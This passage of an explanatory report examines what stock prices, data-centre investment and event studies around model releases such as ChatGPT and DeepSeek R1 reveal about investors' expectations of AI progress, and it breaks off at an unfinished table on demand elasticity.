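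Its weak point is that AI affects a software company's profits in more than one way. Cheaper engineering lowers the company's costs, but it also lets competitors copy its products and customers write their own. If investors expect the lost sales to outweigh the savings, the shares fall even though investors believe productivity will rise. This was a concern in 2026, when the software industry lost $2 trillion in market value, according to The Information.

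Direct measurements of AI's gains so far can serve as a check on the gains that stock prices imply. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI's large effect on programming tasks was considerably smaller for finished software, because people remained a bottleneck in later steps. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not rise. For stock prices to imply a large gain, investors would therefore have to expect companies to remove those bottlenecks.

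Spending on data centres is a more direct sign of expected demand for compute than a share price is, although it reflects the beliefs of managers instead of investors. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), the finance professor Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter of the investment firm Point72 use this spending to estimate how much more productive AI must have become. They add up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $155 billion in 2022. They put the total for 2024 to 2027 at $2,452 billion, using company forecasts for most of 2026 and their own estimates for 2027.

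They assume that companies keep investing until the last dollar only just earns the return their investors require. In their model, the amount of equipment worth owning is then proportional to productivity, so if AI becomes twice as productive, companies want twice as many data centres. If X is the factor by which productivity jumped before 2024, total investment over the four years is:

I = K₀ × (X − 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 × X)

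K₀ is the value of the equipment the companies owned before the boom. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of it wears out each year and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 was just enough to replace that quarter, so K₀ is $620 billion. In the first year, the companies buy enough equipment to bring their total, including the 75% of the old equipment that survives, to X times K₀. In each of the next three years, they replace the quarter of this larger stock that wears out. Setting I to $2,452 billion gives an X of about 2.7.

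To estimate economic growth from there, the forecast assumes a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of 2029 and 2030. AI adds about 5 percentage points to American GDP by 2030 if there are no further jumps, and 58 if there are two. The 2.7 figure comes from investment data, but the 50% expresses maximum uncertainty, so most of the gap between 5 and 58 comes from an assumption.

Share prices enter the calculation only for the years after 2030. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500 were 1.06% of its price. Wachter and Wachter take the required return to be about 8% after inflation and use the Gordon formula to find that dividends must grow by about 7% a year. If jumps in AI productivity produce all of that growth, and each raises productivity by 170%, the probability of a jump must be about 4% a year (7/170). This calculation attributes the growth expected of the entire stock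 market to AI. It also ignores share buybacks, through which American companies return large sums to shareholders. If buybacks came to another 1.5% of the market's value each year, total payouts would need to grow by only about 5.5%.

The investment estimate has a different weakness, which Wachter and Wachter discuss at length. It measures the jump in productivity that managers believe has happened, and they may be wrong, as telecommunications companies were when they laid too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. Each company may also be building as if it will win most of the market, which they cannot all do. When Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company separately, the factor ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Measured productivity gives the estimate little support so far, as Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effect on productivity across the American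 economy still appeared small in mid-2026.

### Profits are a poor measure of capability

If several developers can offer equally good models, competition forces them to pass most of the benefit on to customers. AI could then become far more capable while the profits from selling it barely grow. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026) suggests how large this gap could be. It estimates that American spending on AI compute rose by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while the output of AI, adjusted for quality, rose by more than 2,000% a year. At about those rates, the cost of a given amount of AI work fell by almost 90% a year. Borri and colleagues see the same pattern in data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. The volume of text processed in requests where a model used outside tools grew by orders of magnitude, while the price per unit of text fell.

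Todd tried to bridge this gap by estimating the most that customers would be willing to pay for AI software. He put it at several trillion dollars, compared with revenue of $500 to $800 billion. The ratio between the two is an extra assumption that share prices can't confirm. Chang advised leaving it out, because readers can compare sales with the history of other industries but have little feel for trillions of dollars of "consumer value".

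If AI developers do not keep the benefits of AI, the value of the whole stock market may not reflect them either. It would rise if the companies that use AI kept the benefits, but those companies also compete and may pass the savings on to their own customers. This is less of a problem for forecasting compute. A chipmaker is paid for each processor whether or not the developer that buys it makes a profit, so its share price can be informative about the scale of the build-out even when it is nearly useless as a measure of capability.

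### Shares as insurance against AI

Investors may also buy AI shares as insurance, regardless of how likely they think an AI boom is. Someone who fears losing their salary to AI could buy shares that would soar if that happened. People willingly pay more for insurance than they expect to get back on average.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) builds this motive into a model of share prices. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write all of the paper except its preface. In the model, each year brings a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity. If it happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical investor's share of it halves, so that investor consumes 25% less. AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Because founders and early backers own much of AI, and some of the companies that will profit do not exist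 yet, investors cannot insure themselves fully and instead bid up the listed AI shares.

Chen calculates the ratio of share price to yearly dividend for different probabilities:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

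In Chen's model, with a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and no risk of extinction, AI shares cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. Part of that premium reflects the higher dividends AI shares would pay after a singularity, and the rest is what investors pay for insurance against it. Investors in the model are cautious enough that they would value an extra dollar about 3.2 times as much (0.75⁻⁴) if a singularity cut their consumption by a quarter. They therefore pay for AI shares roughly as if the yearly chance of a singularity were 3%. An analyst who ignored the insurance motive would overestimate the chance investors assign to a singularity by a factor of about three.

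The size of this effect in actual markets is unknown. The model's price-dividend ratios are far below the S&P 500's, which was about 94 in May 2026, so its numbers are better taken as an illustration than as an estimate. The direction is also open to dispute. In Wachter and Wachter's model, AI booms make the economy's future more uncertain, and the extra return that investors require for holding shares rises by about 3 percentage points, which lowers prices. The disagreement is about whether the investors who set share prices expect to be richer or poorer after an AI boom. If they expect to be richer, AI shares pay most when these investors need the money least, which makes the shares a risk instead of a hedge.

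Chen's argument is testable because it implies that the premium should shrink as ordinary investors become able to own more of AI, for example when a private developer lists its shares.

### Outcomes in which money loses its value

A share is worth nothing to its owner if everyone is dead, and perhaps also if AI makes everything so plentiful that nobody needs money. Andrews and Farboodi express this with the stochastic discount factor, M, which is the value today of an extra dollar in a particular future. M is high for futures in which people are poor and would badly need the dollar, and low for those in which they are rich. The price of a future payment Y is the average of M × Y over all possible futures. M may be zero after extinction or in a world without scarcity, in which case those futures add nothing to what investors will pay today, however large Y is.

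Analysts who compare companies can therefore miss a change in how likely investors think it is that money will become worthless. Suppose investors come to believe there is a 10% chance that money will be worthless by 2040, and change no other belief. The value today of a chipmaker's 2040 payments would fall by 10%, and so would the value of a food manufacturer's. Andrews and Farboodi show that the ratio between the prices of two payments due at the same time depends only on the futures in which money still has value. A company whose profits lie further ahead would lose more in total, but it would also lose more after an ordinary rise in the discount rate.

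Property rights might change as well. In another version of Chen's model, the government taxes the owners of AI after a singularity and gives the proceeds to everyone else. People then have less need for insurance, so AI shares are worth less today, although nobody's view of the technology has changed. The tax in the model does not apply to dividends on listed shares. If investors expected a government to take those too, the shares could be cheap even if every investor expected AI to become extremely capable.

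## What happens to share prices when a leading model is released?

When a model is released, investors learn something new about what AI can do, and researchers can look up the date. Few AI developers were publicly traded before 2026, so studies of releases mostly measure how investors expected a new model to affect other companies.

### ChatGPT and the companies whose work it could do

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, studied the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 by looking at companies' workforces. They had ChatGPT classify 19,265 descriptions of work tasks, and counted 14% as directly exposed to generative AI and another 22% as indirectly exposed. From these they calculated each occupation's exposure, then used the occupations of each company's employees to calculate the exposure of 2,518 American companies. The average company scored 35.4%,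 according to a summary, also titled *Generative AI and Firm Values*, by the research centre of the asset manager Mirova.

They then formed a portfolio that bought the most exposed companies and sold short the least exposed. (Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which makes money if the price falls.) The portfolio's return is the difference between the two groups, so most market-wide movement cancels out. Over the two weeks after the release, it earned about 0.45% a day, or 5% in total. The daily return was 0.44% after the market-model adjustment and 0.35% after adjustment with the five-factor model, which also allows for differences in company size, valuation, profitability and investment.

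On average, then, investors thought companies with many exposed workers had become more valuable, though the first version of the study found a significantly negative effect in some industries. Hiring afterwards fits the idea that companies would save on labour. According to Mirova, a company whose exposure was one standard deviation higher posted 8% fewer jobs after ChatGPT's release and paid 0.6% lower hourly wages. Postings fell more where AI could do a job's core tasks and not just the supplementary ones.

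This evidence comes from one date and about ten trading days. On the day ChatGPT came out, the chair of the US Federal Reserve also signalled that interest rates would rise more slowly. Share prices of companies with many office workers may react to that news differently from those of restaurants and building firms, and the five-factor adjustment removes only part of such differences.

Terada (2025), in *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?*, tested Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft separately and found that ChatGPT's release had no significant effect on any of them. This is compatible with the 5%, because a gain of that size at one company could easily fall short of statistical significance. If a share's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2%, its total over ten trading days has to exceed about 12% to be significant. Averaging over many companies removes much of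 that noise. However, the portfolios that Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2024) shows in its account of the study give large companies more weight, so averaging removes less noise than the number of companies suggests.

ChatGPT could also help and hurt the same company. Alphabet employed many people whose work AI might speed up, but investors at first saw the company as a potential loser, according to UCLA Anderson Review. The two effects would partly cancel out in its share price, but Eisfeldt and colleagues were trying to isolate the effect that comes through the workforce.

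Terada found significant share price gains for Microsoft when it added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine and Edge browser, and for Apple when it added the technology to the iPhone's software. Microsoft's share price showed no clear reaction to its investments in OpenAI, of $1 billion and later several billion. Investors seem to have responded once the technology was going into a product that already made money.

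A third study, *Market Dynamics in Response to AI Breakthroughs* (Kodali and Gao, 2024), reported much stronger effects. For 20 leading AI-related companies, it measured returns of 3.94% around the release of ChatGPT (test ratio 3.07), 6.66% around GPT-4 (5.98) and 4.55% around GPT-4o (4.47). But a list of leading AI companies drawn up in 2024 favours those that had done well. If the test treated the 20 companies as independent and their shares had an average correlation of 0.3, correcting for this would reduce the ratios to about 1.2, 2.3 and 1.7. Only the GPT-4 result would remain significant, and GPT-4 was released four days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, while investors were rapidly lowering their forecasts of interest rates.

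### Shares that move with AI use

Borri and colleagues infer which companies AI affects from how share prices move when people use more AI, rather than choosing the companies in advance. Their data cover 380 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, which passed through OpenRouter between January 2024 and April 2026. OpenRouter handled about 2% of the world's token use at the end of that period.

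For each week they calculate the growth in tokens, in dollars spent and in active users, and express each as a number of standard deviations above or below its average. The AI factor is a weighted sum of the three:

AI = 0.665 × tokens + 0.559 × dollars + 0.496 × users

The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the single combination of the series that captures the most variation across them. Here, that combination captures 56.5% of the variation.

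A company's AI beta measures how its shares respond to the factor. Borri and colleagues estimate it from the previous 13 weeks by adding the factor to the market model:

R = a + b × AI + c × Rₘ + e

Here b is the AI beta, and both returns are weekly returns minus the return on a safe asset. Each week, about 3,400 American companies are sorted into five equal groups by AI beta, and each group's performance is recorded the following week.

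The companies with high betas are surprising. In the S&P 500, the advertising software company AppLovin has the highest average beta and the vaccine maker Moderna the lowest. The travel company Expedia and the power company NRG Energy are near the top, while the chip designer AMD is near the bottom. Retail has the most positive exposure of any industry, and high technology's is close to zero.

Some of this ranking must be due to chance. In the top group, a rise of one standard deviation in the AI factor goes with a weekly return about 2.9% higher on average. But these shares typically move by 7.8% a week, and with only 13 observations, that volatility alone produces an error of roughly 2.2% (7.8/√13) in each company's estimate, so a single company's beta is not very reliable. Averages over 680 companies can still be informative, and Borri and colleagues report that the main result stays positive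 when they shrink the noisier estimates towards the average.

Some evidence also suggests that such betas reflect real differences between companies. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) estimated similar betas using only tokens from agents, meaning models that call outside tools to carry out a task. Companies with higher agentic betas were more likely to mention AI agents in their official filings over the next six months, and their job postings grew more slowly.

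Borri and colleagues compare the returns of the top and bottom groups around model releases. They cover 29 releases by developers they class as frontier providers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 36 by others such as xAI, Mistral and Alibaba. The table gives the top group's return minus the bottom group's, from the day of the release to five trading days later. Test ratios are in parentheses, and those above 1.96 are significant.

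| Adjustment | 29 frontier releases | 36 other releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73% (3.31) | 0.98% (2.60) |
| Market model | 1.23% (2.12) | 0.71% (1.75) |
| Five factors | 0.75% (1.39) | 0.24% (0.71) |
| Five factors and momentum | 0.93% (1.80) | 0.25% (0.72) |

Momentum is the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising. Accounting for it matters because companies with high AI betas had already outperformed those with low ones over most of the previous year.

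The reaction to frontier releases is clear in the raw returns but weaker after each adjustment, and with all five factors it is no longer significant at the 5% level. The ratios may also overstate significance because some windows overlap. For example, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash came out on consecutive days in May 2024. The figures do not establish that frontier releases matter more than others, because the raw difference between the two columns is 0.75 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.65 points if the two sets of releases are independent.

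The gap between the groups starts to open before a frontier release and reaches about 3.5% over the period from five trading days before the release to ten days after. Leaks and early access would produce this pattern, but so would steady outperformance by the top group.

That outperformance is the study's main finding. Over 108 weeks from March 2024 to March 2026, the top group beat the bottom group by 60.4 basis points a week (t-statistic 2.85), or about 31% a year before compounding. Controlling for the five factors and momentum reduces the spread to 52.6 basis points. Weighting every company equally gives a spread of only 29.3 basis points, so large companies account for much of the result. When Borri and colleagues control for semiconductor share returns in estimating the betas, the spread is 35.0 basis points, which suggests that some of it came from the chip boom.

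Without the weeks that had a frontier release, the average spread falls from 60.4 to 34.3 basis points and is still significant. The paper concludes that much of the spread builds up gradually. But the 29 releases fall in about 26 of the 108 weeks, and the spread in those weeks must have averaged about 140 basis points, four times as large as in the other weeks. About a quarter of the weeks therefore account for more than half of the total.

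### Reward for risk, revised expectations or an unusual two years

One possible reason that shares that move with AI use keep earning higher returns is that investors dislike the risk. If growth in AI disappointed, these shares would fall together, so investors might demand a higher average return for holding them. Borri and colleagues link their result to earlier research in which investors require compensation for exposure to new technology.

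The spread is so large that this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A test ratio of 2.85 over 108 weeks implies that the portfolio's yearly return was about twice its yearly volatility. The American stock market's long-run return above that of safe assets has been perhaps half its volatility. If investors could expect four times the usual reward for the same risk, they would buy the high-beta shares until their prices rose and the reward shrank.

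The insurance argument that Chen makes even predicts the opposite sign, because people who buy AI shares for protection should accept lower average returns on them. (The argument survives the data all the same, because insurance pays well in years when the insured event comes closer.)

Investors may instead have kept revising their expectations over these two years. If AI advanced faster than they had expected, there would have been repeated, unexpected good news for the companies that stood to gain. Returns were concentrated in release weeks, which favours this interpretation. The smaller spread that persisted in other weeks does little to contradict it, since investors also learn about AI from earnings reports, supply contracts and their own use of the models.

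A series of surprises gives no reason to expect the same returns in future. But if investors were slow to absorb news about AI, the spread could continue until enough traders noticed. The data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

The study also covers only two years, all within one phase of one boom, and the 95% confidence interval for the weekly spread runs from about 19 to 102 basis points. *AI Premium* (Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, 2026), an earlier version of the study, put the spread at 64.1 basis points, so the estimate is fairly stable across revisions, but both versions cover the same period. In other developed countries the spread was only 10 basis points a week, and among mainland Chinese shares it was negative and statistically insignificant. OpenRouter's customers, many of them developers, may not represent AI users in general.

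The most plausible explanation for the bulk of the spread seems to be that AI progressed faster than investors expected, and that the gains went to companies they had partly identified. If so, the spread is evidence of how expectations changed up to March 2026, but a poor guide to returns after that.

### The software falls of early 2026

In the first weeks of 2026, investors began to treat new AI products as bad news for the software industry. On 12 January, Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks with a user's own files. By 18 January, Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026) had linked it to a fall in software shares. But the legal journalist Joanna Goodman later wrote in the *Law Gazette* that Cowork's release had not rattled the markets.

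Nobody disputes the next fall in share prices. On Friday 30 January, Anthropic published 11 plug-ins that adapt Cowork to particular kinds of work, including one that reviews contracts, tracks compliance and sorts confidentiality agreements. Goodman reports that LegalZoom's shares fell nearly 20% the following week, Thomson Reuters' about 15%, and those of the legal publishers RELX and Wolters Kluwer 14% and 13% respectively. (ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* gives 18% for Thomson Reuters.) Salesforce, Adobe and DocuSign fell by 7 to 11%.

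The S&P 500 software and services index lost $830 billion over six days, according to ITPro, and about $1 trillion by the time Cyber Daily published *Anthropic's latest products cause stock market slump as traditional SaaS offerings questioned* (2026). Cyber Daily measures the loss from 28 January, two days before Anthropic released the plug-ins and in the middle of earnings season, so the plug-ins can't have caused all of it.

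Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, and shares in financial-services companies fell. OpenAI released a coding assistant the same day, which Fortune (2026) describes as further pressure on software shares. Later that month, Anthropic promoted its tools for modernising programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still depend on. Shares in IBM, which earns money from such work, fell 13% in a day, according to the market-data vendor Stock Alarm. Between 12 January and 23 February, a broad index of software and services shares lost about a quarter of its value.

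*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) includes an event study of the COBOL news. It compares two groups with a benchmark of seven large software and cloud companies: eight IT services companies, including IBM and Accenture, and 16 banks, insurers and payment companies. From 23 to 25 February, the IT services companies fell 6.4% relative to the benchmark. Most of the fall came on 23 February, and from the 24th onwards they fell only 0.9%.

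The financial companies also fell, by 2.6% relative to the benchmark, even though banks pay for modernisation and should benefit if it becomes cheaper. Perhaps investors feared something else about AI and finance, or were selling anything that the news mentioned. The evidence is limited because the study covers only eight service companies and one date, and its standard errors are calculated as if the companies were independent. The benchmark also includes Salesforce and Adobe, which investors thought AI might hurt too, so the study understates any loss that software and service companies shared.

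Two other studies found similar results. The paper on agents and job postings reports that Green, Li and Papanikolaou found that companies whose products are easy to deliver digitally underperformed around the launch of the plug-ins. FinTech Global's *Generative AI shifts from market boom to disruption risk* describes a study by the research firm Prometeia, which examined S&P 500 companies from five days before to ten days after major AI news. For events between 2022 and 2025, software and IT companies did 0.37% better on average than a standard model predicted. When Prometeia added 13 events from May 2025 to February 2026, the average became 0.75% worse than predicted. These averages are small, but the change from positive to negative suggests that investors had started to see software companies more as competitors of AI than as beneficiaries.

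How soon did investors expect AI to replace these products? The asset manager Bernstein's *Software’s Big Sell-Off* argued that the market was treating disruption as universal and immediate. "Universal" is a fair description of a fall that hit strong and weak companies together. "Immediate" doesn't follow from the prices. Suppose a software company's profits grow by 6% a year, investors require a return of 10%, and they previously saw no risk of replacement. Many different beliefs would then explain a fall of 25%:

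| When AI wipes out the company's profits | Probability that explains a 25% fall |
|---|---|
| At once | 25% |
| After 5 years | 30% |
| After 10 years | 36% |
| After 20 years | 52% |

The falls in software companies' share prices show that investors had become less sure of the companies' distant profits, but give almost no indication of when investors expected the damage to occur. An investor who expected nothing to happen for a decade, and then a one in three chance of ruin, would have paid about the same for the shares as one who feared ruin within the month. The falls would also fit an expectation that profits would be permanently 25% lower, with every company surviving.

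The fall in software shares is little evidence of a leap in capability, because the plug-ins were a minor update that adapted an existing agent to particular jobs. Investors learned that a developer of frontier models intended to sell directly to lawyers and salespeople. Many legal-software companies build their products on models such as Claude, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) warned that those offering little beyond the model itself might be in trouble. On 24 February, Anthropic presented further tools developed with partners, including the data provider FactSet, and software shares recovered somewhat. The models were no weaker than before, but some of the companies that investors had written off now looked like suppliers to Anthropic.

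### Capability news without a reaction

On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4, one of the frontier models in Borri and colleagues' list. Anthropic published a report on AI and jobs the same day. Over the three trading days around that date, the eight IT-service companies in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* had an average abnormal return of −0.04%, while the financial companies fell 3.1%. The service companies' returns are measured against a software benchmark, so a loss they shared with it would not appear. Less than two weeks earlier, the same service companies had lost more than 6% on publicity about a tool for COBOL, an old programming language. That tool threatened a particular source of income, whereas a more capable general model was roughly what everyone expected from OpenAI by then.

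No event study has established that share prices failed to react to the mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in the autumn of 2026, although the proofs look like a more dramatic example. Few share prices could have shown a clear reaction anyway, because OpenAI was still private and Anthropic listed only in November. Nvidia was worth about $5 trillion in mid-2026, and if its daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2.5%, the usual significance test would not detect a gain of less than about $250 billion.

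Investors might think the proofs important even if a perfect measurement showed no share price reaction, because a developer can't charge mathematicians for using a published proof. A proof affects the developer's value only if investors conclude from it that the same model will do work that customers pay for, and that the developer will keep a good part of the payment.

Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculates the yearly revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need after ten years to justify their valuations. Funding rounds valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. If investors require a 15% return and the companies eventually keep 25% of revenue as free cash flow, OpenAI needs $1.32 trillion a year and Anthropic $1.47 trillion. With a 10% required return and a 40% margin, the figures fall to $347 billion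 and $386 billion.

The margin matters far more in this calculation than current sales. Raising it from 25% to 40%, with the required return still at 15%, cuts the revenue OpenAI needs from $1.32 trillion to $797 billion. Doubling both companies' current sales cuts the revenue they need by only 2 to 3%. A stronger model might win customers this year without changing the margin, especially if competitors match it within months. A competitor's improvement, such as Kimi K3, can even lower the value of a listed developer.

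Peterson also draws on the economist David Teece's older argument that the profits from an invention often go to whoever controls what is needed to sell it, such as factories or distribution networks. If a model helps to discover a successful drug, its developer may earn only the usual fee for using the model, while the pharmaceutical company earns the rest. Royalties or a share in the drug would give the developer some of those profits, and Peterson finds public signs that OpenAI wants such arrangements. The announcement of a royalty contract could therefore move a developer's shares more than the discovery would.

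When software shares fell, the Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya saw a contradiction in the market. Investors were selling cloud companies because spending on AI might earn poor returns, and selling software companies because AI would be used widely enough to make their products obsolete. Both fears can be right if AI replaces much of today's software but competition among AI developers gives customers most of the benefit.

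## What did DeepSeek R1 and other efficiency news say about demand for chips?

Chip shares fell in early 2025 because investors worried that AI would need less hardware, while software shares fell a year later because investors expected AI to take over more work.

The news behind that earlier fall came out in stages. In December 2024 DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released an open-weight model called V3 and a report that put its training cost at $5.576 million. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, made by further training V3 to work through problems step by step. Share prices moved little for a week. By Sunday 26 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and on Monday Nvidia's shares fell 17%.

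### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calculates the figure by multiplying the hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a weaker version of Nvidia's leading processor that Nvidia designed for sale in China under the 2022 export controls.

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
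| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training on instructions and feedback | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

According to the same document, the figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs. It covers only rent for chip time, so it also leaves out salaries and the price of the 2,048 chips in the cluster, which would have been about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each. It doesn't include the training that turned V3 into R1 either, although that seems to have been cheap. Taboga cites a figure of about $294,000, from a later peer-reviewed account, for the computing cost of R1's reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers.

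V3 was cheap to train partly because it is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 2.9 × 10²⁴ with its own formulas and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours. That is close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported, so the reported figure is believable. However, this check covers a single training run and doesn't show what DeepSeek spent in total.

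Most news reports dropped these qualifications. Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had spent only $5.6 million "developing its model", and compared this with the billions that American companies had put into AI. Those billions also paid for data centres, research and running models for customers. A fairer comparison is with the computing cost of other single training runs. Taboga quotes estimates from Stanford's AI Index of $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. By that standard, V3 was still 14 to 34 times cheaper.

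But savings on final training runs could not by themselves remove much demand for chips. Fifty runs at $170 million each would cost $8.5 billion, while the five largest American buyers of data-centre equipment spent $155 billion on capital investment in 2022, before the boom. The $590 billion fall in Nvidia's market value therefore makes sense only if investors had been expecting far larger training runs in future, or thought that running models would become cheaper too.

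R1's low prices suggested that it needed fewer chips to run than comparable models. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for o1-preview, its comparable reasoning model ($15 and $60). GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that was weaker at reasoning, was only about 4.6 times as expensive as R1. Prices also include a profit margin, so part of the 27-fold difference may reflect OpenAI's profit on o1-preview rather than the number of chips it needed.

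### Which shares fell

The table combines closing figures for 27 January from Taboga and from Hansen and Alpert.

| | Main link to AI | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra | Sells electricity | −28% |
| GE Vernova | Makes turbines and grid equipment | −21.5% |
| Constellation Energy | Sells electricity | −20.8% |
| Nvidia | Designs AI chips | −17.0% |
| SOX index | 30 chip companies | −9.1% |
| Alphabet | Builds models, rents out compute | −4.2% |
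| Microsoft | Rents out compute, part-owner of OpenAI | −2.1% |
| Amazon | Rents out compute | +0.2% |
| Meta | Uses AI in its own products | +1.9% |
| Apple | Uses AI in its own products | +3.3% |

Oracle's shares fell roughly 15% during the day, according to Nusca (2025), in *DeepSeek*. Oracle rents out data centres and was a main backer of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project announced the week before. In Tokyo, shares in SoftBank, another Stargate backer, and Advantest, which makes chip-testing equipment, had each fallen more than 8% before New York opened. Given this timing, investors were probably reacting to something they had learned by the end of the weekend.

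Meta did not fall with the rest, which suggests that investors had not lost faith in AI. It was among the largest buyers of AI chips, and that spending would pay off only if AI improved its products. Meta gave its own models away, so a free competitor took little revenue from it, and it stood to save money if good models needed fewer chips. A cheap model that anyone may use also helps Apple, which had spent the previous year under suspicion of falling behind in AI. Among investment funds, a large one that holds a broad range of AI companies lost 2.7%, while one that holds chip companies lost 9.8%.

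Nvidia's shares may also have fallen because investors expected it to lose pricing power. DeepSeek had used weakened chips, so customers might stop paying so much for the best ones. But cheaper chips would not reduce the electricity that data centres use, and some power companies fell further than Nvidia did. Southern, Duke Energy and American Electric Power, which charge prices set mostly by regulators, rose that day. The companies that fell sell power or equipment at prices that depend more on how fast demand grows. This fits with investors now expecting the industry to run less compute than they had thought.

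The journalist Jeremy Kahn also suggested in Nusca's newsletter that Nvidia might lose some sales to AMD and to the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves if the industry moved towards running finished models, because Nvidia's advantage is greatest in training. Investors don't seem to have been betting on that, since AMD also fell sharply and Broadcom, which helps Google design its chips, was down 16% at midday.

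Investors may instead have been getting out of a crowded trade, which is harder to exclude. Chipmakers and power companies had risen together on the AI boom, and funds that held both may have sold both once prices began to fall. That could explain why Vistra, which the news affected less directly, lost more than Nvidia. The two explanations would produce nearly the same pattern, because the shares that had gained from expected demand for compute were also the most exposed to a fall in it. Perhaps the best evidence for the compute explanation is that Nvidia fell only 4.6% when Kimi K3, an equally impressive Chinese model at ordinary prices, appeared in July 2026.

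### Companies that use AI

If investors expected AI to become cheaper without becoming less useful, they should have raised their valuations of the companies that use it. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) tests this with 3,474 American companies, excluding AI developers and hardware makers. Zhao, a doctoral researcher at Singapore Management University, counts a company as exposed if generative AI came up at least once in its earnings calls in 2023 and 2024. By this measure, 733 companies were exposed.

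Over the six trading days from 21 to 28 January, the exposed companies' cumulative abnormal returns were about 1.2 percentage points higher than the others', after adjustment for industry, size, profitability and other characteristics (test ratio 2.63). Companies that had mentioned only older kinds of AI did not gain. A separate sample combined seven large technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, with the makers of computers and electronics. Its average cumulative abnormal return was −4.6%, and the companies in it that had discussed generative AI did worse than those that had not.

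The gain was larger for companies that were young or short of money, as one would expect if high prices had kept them from using AI. It was also larger for companies that do a lot of research or face close competitors. Zhao attributes the second pattern to privacy, because a company can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending secrets to a developer. Some of the 1.2% gain may therefore have come from R1's openness, and would have occurred even if R1 had cost as much to run as o1.

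Zhao multiplies the 1.2% by the exposed companies' combined market value of $16.7 trillion and gets a gain of about $200 billion. That estimate is probably too high, because the regression weights every company equally and the effect was stronger among small companies. Even $200 billion is only about a third of what Nvidia alone lost.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than a sample of thousands of companies suggests, because their returns were all measured around the same event. If the exposed companies' returns still had an average correlation of 0.01 after the adjustments, Kolari and Pynnönen's correction would cut the ratio of 2.63 to about 0.9. Zhao finds no difference between the groups over the six trading days before R1, but that is only one comparison period, and Cohn and colleagues recommend 199.

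Exposed companies kept outperforming over the following month (ratio 2.76), although other news could have contributed over that period. The effect was stronger among Chinese companies. Zhao asked 925 of them whether they were using DeepSeek, through websites where investors can question listed companies. About 23% said they had deployed it and 32% said they planned to, but companies have an obvious reason to sound enthusiastic when investors are reading the answers.

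### When efficiency reduces spending on compute

Whether cheaper AI means fewer chips depends on how much more of it people use. Let c be the cost of a unit of AI work, such as answering a question, and let Q be the number of units that customers buy. Economists describe the response with the elasticity of demand, e. If the cost falls by 1%, customers buy about e% more. When e is the same at every price, demand is:

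Q = A × c^(−e)

Here A is a constant that reflects the size of the market. Total spending is the cost per unit times the number of units:

S = c × Q = A × c^(1−e)

If the cost falls by a factor of k, from c to c/k, the ratio of new to old spending is:

(c/k)^(1−e) / c^(1−e) = k^(e−1)

Suppose AI work becomes ten times cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.8, customers buy 6.3 times as much of it (10^0.8) at a tenth of the price, so spending falls to 0.63 of what it was. With an elasticity of 1.2, they buy 15.8 times as much and spending rises by a factor of 1.58. An elasticity of exactly 1 leaves spending unchanged. The size of the saving makes the change larger or smaller but never reverses its direction:

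| Fall in cost | e = 0.5 | e = 0.8 | e = 1.2 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
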